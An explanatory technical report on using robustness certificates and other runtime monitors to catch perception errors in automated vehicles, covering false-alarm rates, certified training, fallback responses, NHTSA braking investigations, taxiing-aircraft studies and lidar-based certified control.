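With a more accurate network, a smaller share of the alarms would be real. If the error rate fell to 0.1% and the other rates stayed the same, the check would still raise almost 4,000 alarms an hour, but fewer than 1% of them would be real. For at least half of the alarms to be real at the original error rate, the check could flag at most 0.76% of correct answers. For only one false alarm an hour, it could flag about 0.003%.

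Cheng considers a false-alarm level of 1% unacceptable for autonomous driving. At 10 frames a second, that would be 360 false alarms an hour. Even the 0.125% that his improved monitor reached on the race track would be 45 an hour. That monitor tests familiarity rather than robustness, but a vehicle would have to respond to its alarms in the same way as to alarms from a robustness check.

### Many objects in one frame

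A street scene contains many objects, and a detector labels each of them. If the check flags each correctly labeled object with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alarm in a frame with 20 objects is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

If the check flagged 11% of objects, about 90% of frames would contain an alarm. To keep alarms to 1% of frames, it could flag only about 0.05% of objects.

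In practice, alarms are unlikely to be independent, since fog or glare affects many objects at once. This concentrates the alarms in fewer frames, so the share of affected frames would be lower than 18%, though never below the 1% for a single object. A vehicle could also check only the objects near its path. But it needs the perception network to locate them, so a misplaced object might not be checked.

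### Waiting for several frames

A vehicle could ignore alarms until the check flags three frames in a row. At 10 frames a second, the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a vehicle traveling at 20 m/s covers 4 meters in that time.

This rule works very well if alarms in successive frames are independent. The 4,190 flagged frames in the example would form about 3,700 runs, and only about 50 of those would last at least three frames, so the rule would prevent nearly 99% of the fallbacks. However, neighboring frames are alike, so a frame close to a boundary is usually followed by another. If each flagged frame had a 90% chance of being followed by another flagged frame, the same 4,190 frames would form about 420 runs. About 340 of those would last at least three frames, so the rule would prevent only 19% of the fallbacks.

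Waiting also misses real errors. An error that lasts for one or two frames may never trigger the fallback. If the check flags each wrong frame with an independent probability of 75%, it flags all three frames of a three-frame error only 42% of the time.

### False alarms of current certified networks

The share of correctly classified test pictures that a certifier fails to certify is a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate on the road, assuming the vehicle's frames resemble the test pictures and are undisturbed.

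*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the highest certified accuracies so far for L2 changes. Its networks use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Multiplying the constants of many layers then doesn't increase the bound. The largest network has two billion parameters. The table gives percentages of test pictures, with false alarms calculated by subtraction.

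| Data | L2 budget | Correct | Correct and certified | False alarms | Share of correct answers not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 11.0 | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.282 | 92.7 | 68.6 | 24.1 | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.424 | 92.7 | 55.8 | 36.9 | 39.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.141 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 15.8 | 27.7% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 | 18.6 | 45.4% |

The lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 11.0% of all pictures, would mean almost 4,000 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second. Even the best MNIST result of Melis and colleagues would mean about 260 an hour. The budgets are also tiny for large pictures. On ImageNet, an L2 budget of 0.141 is about a tenth of the change from raising every pixel value by one 8-bit step.

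Disturbed frames would fail the check more often, because they are sure to pass only if the undisturbed frame has a certified radius of at least twice the budget. On CIFAR-10, an attacker limited to disturbances of 0.141 might therefore trigger alarms on up to 26% of the pictures that the network classifies correctly, compared with 12% when the pictures are undisturbed.

A higher certified accuracy does not always mean fewer false alarms, because the measure counts a wrong answer and an uncertified correct answer the same way. The best earlier network that Hu and colleagues list for ImageNet at 0.141 was correct on 52.3% of pictures and both correct and certified on 40.7%, so it failed to certify 22% of its correct answers. The new network has a slightly higher certified accuracy but fails to certify 28% of its correct answers.

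*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that Lipschitz methods are also the strongest for L-infinity changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. SortNet, the best one that Melis and colleagues list, is correct on 54.84% of pictures and certified on 40.39%, so the check would raise an alarm on 26% of its correct answers.

Some published figures are too optimistic. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found that researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate CIFAR-10 images to choose the settings, every method they tested gave worse combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. They also found that progress has stalled for perturbations of size 8/255, where the oldest method is still among the best.

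There are few recent results for traffic signs. In Franco and colleagues' 2024 tests, an ordinary convolutional network failed to certify about 19% of its correct answers at an L-infinity budget of about 0.003. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses a different kind of budget, a patch that covers 2.4% of the picture and may contain anything. The defense runs the network 666 times per picture, masking different parts each time. Training with these masks raised certified accuracy from 1.7% to 53.5% on one network and from 4.8% to 60.0% on another. The same networks correctly labeled 80.9% and 85.7% of signs with adversarial patches. Accuracy without patches is presumably at least as high, so 30% or more of the correct answers had no certificate.

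### Smaller budgets and certified training

Engineers can reduce false alarms by choosing a smaller budget. On CIFAR-10, lowering it from 0.424 to 0.141 cuts the share of correct answers that raise an alarm from 40% to 12%. But the certificate then covers only smaller disturbances, and more wrong answers pass the check. Engineers also have little room to lower the budget further, since 0.141 already covers only very faint disturbances.

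Certified training instead moves the boundaries away from the training pictures and makes the remaining distance easier to prove. Melis and colleagues combine two goals in the training loss:

(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (loss under interval bounds).

The first term uses an attack to alter each training picture, and trains the network to give the altered picture the same class probabilities that a robust teacher network gives the original. The second term uses interval propagation to compute the worst scores that any change within the budget might produce. A large α makes proofs easier but lowers ordinary accuracy. As α falls, both ordinary and certified accuracy improve at first, and then certified accuracy drops sharply.

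The certifiable network is much less accurate than the teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher was wrong on 11.3% of pictures and the certifiable network on 20.8%. At 8/255, the error rates were 26.5% and 46.3%. A manufacturer that used the certifiable network would get a check that passes more often, but the network would make almost twice as many mistakes.

More training data helps, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Better training settings can also help. Kaulen and colleagues searched many settings at once and found combinations that improved both ordinary and certified accuracy over most published results. They recommend training networks to be quick to verify instead of giving verifiers more time. For two methods on CIFAR-10, cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds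 per picture reduced total verification time by more than 80% without changing the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. The recommendation suits a vehicle, although a vehicle would need a far greater reduction in verification time.

### Different budgets for different mistakes

An ordinary check applies the same budget to every change of label, although some changes matter much more than others on the road. Suppose "pedestrian" scores 3.0, "cyclist" 2.6 and "clear road" 1.0, and a Lipschitz constant of 8 limits how fast the gap between any two scores can change. At a budget of 0.1, each gap can shrink by up to 0.8. The check raises an alarm because "cyclist" is only 0.4 below "pedestrian", even though "clear road" is 2.0 below and could not become the top score.

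A check with separate budgets could require robustness to disturbances of up to 0.1 against "clear road" but only 0.04 against "cyclist". "Cyclist" can then gain at most 0.32, so the frame passes. However, the check no longer guarantees that a disturbance between 0.04 and 0.1 won't change the label from "pedestrian" to "cyclist". For a Lipschitz certifier, separate budgets add almost no computation.

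Someone has to decide which mistakes deserve a smaller budget. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) has a table that is a possible starting point. It gives every confusion between German traffic signs a grade of 0, 1 or 2, with 2 the most dangerous. The grade depends on the direction of the mistake, so reading a 30 sign as 50 has grade 2, but reading a 50 sign as 30 has grade 1. A check could therefore require a large budget against "30" when the network answers "50", and a smaller one against "50" when it answers "30". However, the grades were not designed for setting budgets, and a slow vehicle can also be a hazard on a fast road.

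### Ignoring harmless changes of label

Leino and Fredrikson go further in *Relaxing Local Robustness* and let some classes lie next to each other with no gap at all. Let Fᵏ(x) be the set of the k classes with the highest scores. An input is relaxed top-K robust if, for some k no larger than K,

Fᵏ(x′) = Fᵏ(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The classes in the set may change order, but no other class may enter it. For K = 1, this is ordinary robustness.

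In the pedestrian example, the check fails for k = 1. For k = 2, it compares both "pedestrian" and "cyclist" with the highest score that "clear road" could reach, which is 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8. Both stay ahead, by 1.2 and 0.8, so the check certifies that "pedestrian" and "cyclist" remain the two highest-scoring classes.

The network determines which classes share a set under this rule, and some combinations could be dangerous. Affinity robustness also requires the set to lie within a group of classes that engineers approved in advance. They could approve "car" and "van" as a group, for example, but not "pedestrian" and "clear road".

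Leino and Fredrikson trained networks for each rule and tested them at an L2 budget of 0.141. EuroSAT is a set of satellite images in ten land-use classes. The alarm rates below count alarms on wrong answers as well as false alarms.

| Data | Rule | Correct and certified | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | ordinary robustness | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | any set of up to three classes | 90.8% | 7.3% |
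| EuroSAT | approved groups with highway, river and crops | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ordinary robustness | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | any set of up to five classes | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | approved groups of five related classes | 32.3% | 59.9% |

"Correct" means only that the true class is in the certified set, so the figures for different rules aren't directly comparable. The gain on EuroSAT is large because its classes overlap. A picture of a highway through farmland can reasonably have either label, and the ordinary certified network rejected 39% of highway pictures. Using the approved groups lost much of this gain. On CIFAR-100, every rule still raised alarms on more than half of the pictures.

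About 80% of the certified pictures also had the stronger guarantee, a certificate for a single class. On the rest, a vehicle would know only that the object belongs to one of several classes and would have to plan for all of them. That is easy when the classes are car and van but harder when they are pedestrian and cyclist, because pedestrians and cyclists move at different speeds.

Relaxed robustness does least to reduce false alarms where a mistake would be most serious. No engineer could approve a group that contains both "pedestrian" and "clear road", so a correctly detected pedestrian close to the boundary between those two classes would still raise a false alarm.

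## What the vehicle does after an alarm and what a safety case may claim

The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback it triggers. If the vehicle only ignores one camera frame, the passengers won't notice, but if it brakes hard on a highway, the car behind may hit it.

### Five possible responses

*Certified Control* gives the general rule that any monitor should intervene only when the planned action would be a safety risk. The table lists five responses, from least to most disruptive. The frequencies are rough judgments, not published limits.

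| Response | What it requires | How often a vehicle could bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last tracked estimate | a correct detection moments earlier | many times a minute, for a fraction of a second |
| Rely on another sensor | a sensor that can answer the same question | many times a minute, if the other sensor is good enough |
| Slow down gently | enough space behind the vehicle | a few times an hour |
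| Hand over to a person | an attentive driver and several seconds | a few times a month |
| Stop | a safe place to stop | once in 1,000 hours or less |

A tracker estimates each object's position and speed from earlier frames and predicts where the object will be next. Suppose the tracker assumes a constant speed, and the car ahead starts braking at 6 m/s² just as the alarms begin. After t seconds, the predicted position is wrong by ½·6·t² meters, which is 3 centimeters after 0.1 seconds, 3 meters after one second and 12 meters after two. A tracker can therefore replace detections from an occasional frame that raises an alarm, but not from a long run of them, and it can't help with an object that the network has never detected.

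A second sensor can cover longer gaps, but only for some tasks. For example, a lidar can measure the distance to the car ahead, but it can't detect the color of a traffic light.

Slowing down gives the vehicle more time. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 100 to 80 km/h shortens it by 36%. But in the earlier example of clustered alarms, about 340 runs of alarms an hour lasted at least three frames. A vehicle that slowed down for each one would do so about every 11 seconds.

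*Certified Control* calls even a handover to a human driver problematic, because people become less attentive when they watch a system that rarely requires them to act. Fewer alarms would therefore leave the driver less prepared for each one. A robotaxi may have no driver to take over.

Stopping is the last resort. At 10 frames a second, a limit of one unneeded stop per 1,000 hours would allow one such stop in 36 million frames. The risk of a stop also depends heavily on where the vehicle stands, according to an official analysis quoted in *Cruise closes one robotaxi investigation with a recall*. The analysis reviewed cases in which robotaxis run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, became immobilized. None of those cases led to a crash or injury.

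### Injuries from unneeded braking

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated several vehicles that braked without good reason. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) covers 258 automated vehicles and concludes that they contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Zoox acknowledged in its recall notice that its software may have braked unnecessarily hard because it was overcautious or wrongly predicted a collision. Zoox corrected the problem with a software update.

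In its investigation of Cruise, NHTSA counted four injuries in reported crashes that involved hard braking. The Washington Times (2024) reports that investigators analyzed 7,632 incidents and found 10 collisions. Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles, although it disagreed that a recall was necessary. According to NHTSA's recall document, the software could brake unexpectedly if it misjudged the path of a road user close behind, if that road user's closeness made the sensors less precise, or if the software responded wrongly to a perceived risk ahead.

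Ten collisions in 7,632 events is about one in 760. If a robustness check caused one unneeded hard braking an hour and the same rate applied, the vehicle would have a collision about every 760 hours. This estimate is rough because some of Cruise's braking was probably justified and some of the collisions might have happened anyway.

Milder braking appears to do less harm. When NHTSA investigated Tesla's driver assistance, complaints typically described cars slowing by 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds at highway speed, and the agency identified no collisions. Reports fell from 45 in 2024 to three since the start of 2026, according to The Brake Report, and NHTSA closed the case. These cars had a driver who could override the braking, but a robotaxi may have no driver.

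Investigations of Honda's automatic emergency braking concern many more cars. NHTSA listed 475 reports of unneeded braking, with three crashes and eight injuries, for an estimated 295,125 Insight and Passport vehicles. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents for the CR-V and Accord that may relate to the same problem. These figures come from documents that opened or extended investigations, so they include allegations NHTSA had not yet confirmed.

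These documents show that braking is not a safe default, so engineers have to weigh the harm from false alarms against the errors the check catches. None of the documents attributes the braking it describes to a failed robustness certificate.

### Keeping a safe plan that does not need the camera

A fallback can also fail because the vehicle chooses it too late. A drone that loses its vision above a busy road can't safely land there. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone designed a controller that avoids such positions in advance. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

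The design depends on a recovery region, a set of states in which the system can stay safe without its perception network. For a taxiing aircraft, the region consists of all the states in which the aircraft has stopped on the runway. The controller works as follows:

1. Engineers set a limit on the perception errors that the controller must tolerate.
2. At every step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan may use only measurements that remain reliable, such as wheel speed.
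3. The fallback plan must reach the recovery region for every disturbance and every tolerated error.
4. Both plans must begin with the same action, which the controller carries out.
5. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the controller continues the fallback plan it has already begun. It doesn't need a new estimate from the camera.

In simulation, a drone with this controller slowed down before a road and did not cross until it was certain to reach a landing area on the far side. A car could apply the same principle at a railway crossing by entering only if it could also get out without using its camera.

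The controller is safe only if the monitor raises an alarm by the time perception errors exceed the tolerated limit. Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction to set the monitor's threshold. They record a set of runs and collect the monitor's score at the first moment in each run when the error exceeds the limit.

Suppose engineers have 99 such scores and accept a 5% chance of missing a failure. The monitor then raises an alarm when the current score is higher than at least five of the 99. The chance of missing a failure is provably at most 5% plus 1/(99 + 1), or 6%. This limit applies to a whole run, so it holds even though successive frames resemble one another, but only if the test runs come from the same source as the calibration runs.

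The number of recorded failures limits how strict the guarantee can be. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 failures, and guaranteeing one in a million requires almost a million. With fewer failures, the monitor would have to raise an alarm all the time. The overall risk of an undetected failure is lower than the miss rate because most trips have no failure. If perception failed on one trip in 1,000, a miss rate of 5% would leave one undetected failure in 20,000 trips.

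Sinha and colleagues tested the design in a flight simulator, where a network estimated a taxiing aircraft's position and heading from camera images. They had trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the test conditions included rain, snow and darkness. They tolerated errors of up to 1.3 meters in position and 7 degrees in heading. They used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing.

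The share of missed failures stayed within the proven bound at every tolerance tested. At a tolerance of 5%, the monitor almost never stopped an aircraft whose perception error stayed within the error limit. At 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those the monitor stopped would otherwise have left it. The remaining stops were unnecessary, although the perception error may have exceeded its limit in many of them.

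The monitor used the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, which tests familiarity rather than robustness. The same calibration would work with a robustness radius as the score, and the guarantee on missed failures would still hold. But if many failures had large radii, the threshold would have to be so strict that the aircraft stopped constantly. This is a serious possibility, because the radius was poor at identifying unfamiliar traffic-sign pictures.

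The test is also easier than driving on a road because an aircraft can safely stop on an empty simulated runway, whereas a car may have traffic behind it. Sinha and colleagues' controller cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so a single false alarm ends the trip.

### Measuring what a guard does for a taxiing aircraft

Another taxiing study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), estimated how much a monitor improves the safety of the whole system. TaxiNet is a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the center line of a taxiway. The study analyzed TaxiNet with and without a guard, the paper's term for a check that rejects some images.

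The guard used rules about neuron values. To find these rules, a program searched TaxiNet's responses to 5,554 test images for combinations of neuron values that occurred only when the estimated position was wrong by more than 1 meter or the estimated heading by more than 5 degrees. In operation, the guard rejects any image that produces one of the selected combinations. It therefore warns of likely errors based on patterns learned from test data, but does not certify robustness.

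Păsăreanu and colleagues could not use an existing robustness checker because TaxiNet outputs numbers instead of labels, it uses a curved activation function instead of ReLU, and they did not have its training data. For their analysis, they sorted its outputs into five classes of position and three of heading.

| Measure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 11,108 | 9,125 |
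| Correct position class | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Correct heading class | 69.99% | 76.00% |
| Average position error | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
| Average heading error | 7.86° | 6.39° |

The guard rejected 1,983 images. Subtraction shows that TaxiNet had chosen the wrong heading class on 1,143 of them and the right one on 840. The guard rejected about a third of the images whose heading TaxiNet got wrong and 11% of those it got right.

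To find out how this affects the aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table that gives the chance of each estimate for each true state. They combined the table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. Using a program, they calculated that the guard lowered both the chance of leaving the taxiway and the chance of turning more than 35 degrees.

We can work out the first two control steps from the published probabilities. The aircraft starts on the center line, heading straight. When it turns too far, it has almost always turned right by mistake and then turned right again while already pointing right.

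| Step | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken first right turn | 26.6% | 23.7% |
| Second right turn after the first | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.98% | 0.43% |

The guard more than halves the risk, although it raises the accuracy of the heading class by only six percentage points. The percentages come from a very coarse model, so they are more useful for comparing the two versions than for predicting a real aircraft's behavior. The analysis also assumes that operating conditions match the test images.

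The fallback is to read the camera again after a rejection and to abort after ten rejections in a row. The model treats each new reading as independent, so the chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But consecutive images are similar. If each rejection had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability would be 0.179 × 0.9⁹, or about 7%. An analysis for a car would have to measure this dependence.

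Engineers could use the same method to evaluate a robustness check. They would need to measure how many frames receive a certificate and how often the network is wrong on those frames. *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* suggests using certifiers such as GloRo as guards against adversarial inputs and OOD detectors as guards against unfamiliar ones. The TaxiNet experiments did not test either kind of guard.

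Păsăreanu also describes a monitor that ignores errors with no effect on safety. A program works out which sequences of position and heading estimates the controller can handle without leaving the safe range. The monitor stops the aircraft only if the network's estimates depart from those sequences. In an automated vehicle, such a monitor might allow the network to confuse "car" and "van" if the planned movement would be safe in either case. Defining the safe sequences is much harder on a road with other drivers than on an empty taxiway.

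### When an attacker wants the fallback

A fallback gives an attacker a second way to cause harm. Instead of making the network give a wrong answer, the attacker may only need to trigger the fallback by making the certifier fail, even if the network's answer stays correct.

The training-data attack by Lorenz and colleagues, described earlier, cut certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points. They adapted existing defenses to the attack, but these had little or no effect. They warn that even a manufacturer that trains no networks itself is exposed, because a supplier could deliver a network that already contains the weakness.

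Lorenz and colleagues describe the resulting harm as a loss of integrity or availability. If the vehicle falls back on a less accurate sensor, it keeps moving but makes more mistakes. If it stops, it avoids those mistakes but no longer provides transport. When vehicles in a fleet use the same network, one trigger could affect many of them at once.

An attacker who can't influence training may still cause alarms by slightly altering frames, as Leino and colleagues showed for image classifiers. The fallback therefore has to be safe wherever an attacker might trigger it, which supports preparing a safe plan at every step, as Sinha and colleagues do.

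Misleading inputs can also receive robustness certificates, so *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) warns against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is correct.

### What a certificate can support

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Certified Control* describes it as a chain in which every link, from the software to the sensors and the behavior of people, needs its own justification. Test driving alone is a slow alternative. The paper cites an estimate that an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. Any change to the software would weaken that evidence.

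A robustness check can support one step in the safety case's argument. For a classifier, the claim could be: "For every object reported in this frame, no disturbance of at most ε changed the label, or the vehicle entered its fallback." The table distinguishes this claim from others that might seem to follow from it.

| Claim | What a certificate contributes | What else the safety case needs |
|---|---|---|
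| No change within the budget could alter this label | a proof, or a statement at a set confidence level | evidence that the certifier and its stored constants are correct |
| The actual disturbance did not alter this label | a proof, if the disturbance was within the budget | evidence about the size of disturbances on the road |
| The label is correct | at most statistical evidence | labeled tests of certified answers in matching conditions |
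| The detector found every object | nothing | separate evidence that the road is clear |
| The planned movement is safe | one part of the argument | evidence about perception, planning and braking together |

The first claim also requires the certifier to analyze the same weights that the vehicle uses. The earlier conditions on rounding and majority votes apply to this claim too.

For the third claim, engineers need the rate of certified errors. In the earlier example of an hour's driving, the check missed a quarter of the wrong answers. Even if every fallback were safe, the check would cut the number of wrong answers the vehicle acts on by only a factor of four. If a safety case requires a 1,000-fold reduction, other safeguards would have to provide the rest.

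Objects that the detector misses are the most serious gap. If the network draws no box around a pedestrian, the check has no label to certify and may raise no alarm. A segmentation network labels the pedestrian's pixels, but if the label is "road", a certificate only proves that small changes to the frame would not correct the mistake.

*Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* (Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues) lists unregistered objects among the most likely and consequential perception errors. It cites a study of nearly 160,000 disengagements (events where an automated system gives up control or a person takes over). The study attributed 21% of them directly to perception, mostly to errors in detecting objects. Perception may have contributed indirectly to another 53%.

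### Failures that affect the network and the check together

A second safeguard adds much protection only if it rarely fails at the same time as the first. Suppose a perception network is wrong on one frame in 1,000, and a second safeguard misses one dangerous situation in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail on one frame in 100,000.

A robustness check examines the same network on the same frame, so it isn't independent in this way. In Franco and colleagues' summary example, about a quarter of the wrong answers received a certificate. At that rate, the network would be wrong and still pass the check on one frame in 4,000, 25 times as often as with the independent safeguard. The share could be higher for unfamiliar objects, such as the dog in the earlier example, which the network labels "road" by a wide margin.

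When one cause defeats both safeguards, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Better proofs can't prevent it, because the certifier worked correctly. The vehicle needs evidence that doesn't depend on the network's interpretation of the scene.

*Certified Control*, introduced earlier as a way to check the driving decision, shows how a lidar can supply such evidence. Each reflection shows that nothing blocked the laser between the sensor and the point it hit. The main controller selects points that support its plan to continue, and the sensor signs them so that the controller can't invent any. A small monitor then checks three things:

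1. Every point lies beyond the stopping distance.
2. The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane.
3. The gaps between neighboring points do not exceed a set size.

For example, if the gaps are at most 10 centimeters wide and 20 centimeters high, no obstacle both wider and taller than that can be within the stopping distance. The package of points is also called a certificate, but it concerns free space on the road rather than the stability of a label.

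The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller that prepares the evidence, so formal verification was practical. Its developers tested it on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. When the controller removed the reflections from the confetti, the remaining points were dense enough for the car to continue. When it wrongly removed the reflections from plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, the removal left a gap in the points and the monitor blocked the action. The monitor can therefore catch the omission of a real obstacle, which a robustness check on labels can't do.

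This evidence has its own weaknesses. The monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock, and it can miss an obstacle that is tall but very thin. The monitor and the controller both rely on the lidar, so a faulty sensor could give wrong data to both. The monitor can also raise false alarms, because the controller may fail to assemble good evidence even when the road is clear.

Guajardo and colleagues extended the idea to a whole scene in the CARLA driving simulator. Their monitor divides the space ahead into a grid and requires at least one lidar point in every cell, so the controller can't leave out part of the scene. It also checks the distance and speed of each group of points. In a scenario based on the 2018 Arizona crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, the monitor detected that the bicycle was too close and would have ordered emergency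 braking. But some checks can fail when nothing is wrong if a surface is at a steep angle to the sensor, and they do not yet allow for sensor noise. Neither project reports a false-alarm rate that engineers could compare with those of robustness checks.

A robustness certificate could still add to this evidence, for example by showing that small changes to a camera frame did not alter the label assigned to a speed-limit sign. Lidar points can't show this, even when they can show that a lane is clear.

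### Standards and adoption

Several documents are relevant to a vehicle's safety case. ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when no component is broken, ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous products. The United Nations also develops rules for automated driving systems. A general requirement to monitor perception would not specify which property to monitor, so engineers could choose a familiarity monitor, a comparison between sensors or a robustness check.

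Lorenz and colleagues write that European Union guidelines and legislation have adopted the combination of a model, a verifier and a fallback. That is much broader than a requirement to certify each input, which would be very hard to meet for a full-size detector with current methods.

Mangal and colleagues observed in 2023 that certified defenses were not widely adopted in practice. The designs described here that come closest to a working vehicle used other evidence: reconstruction error for the simulated aircraft, neuron values for TaxiNet, and lidar points for the small car.
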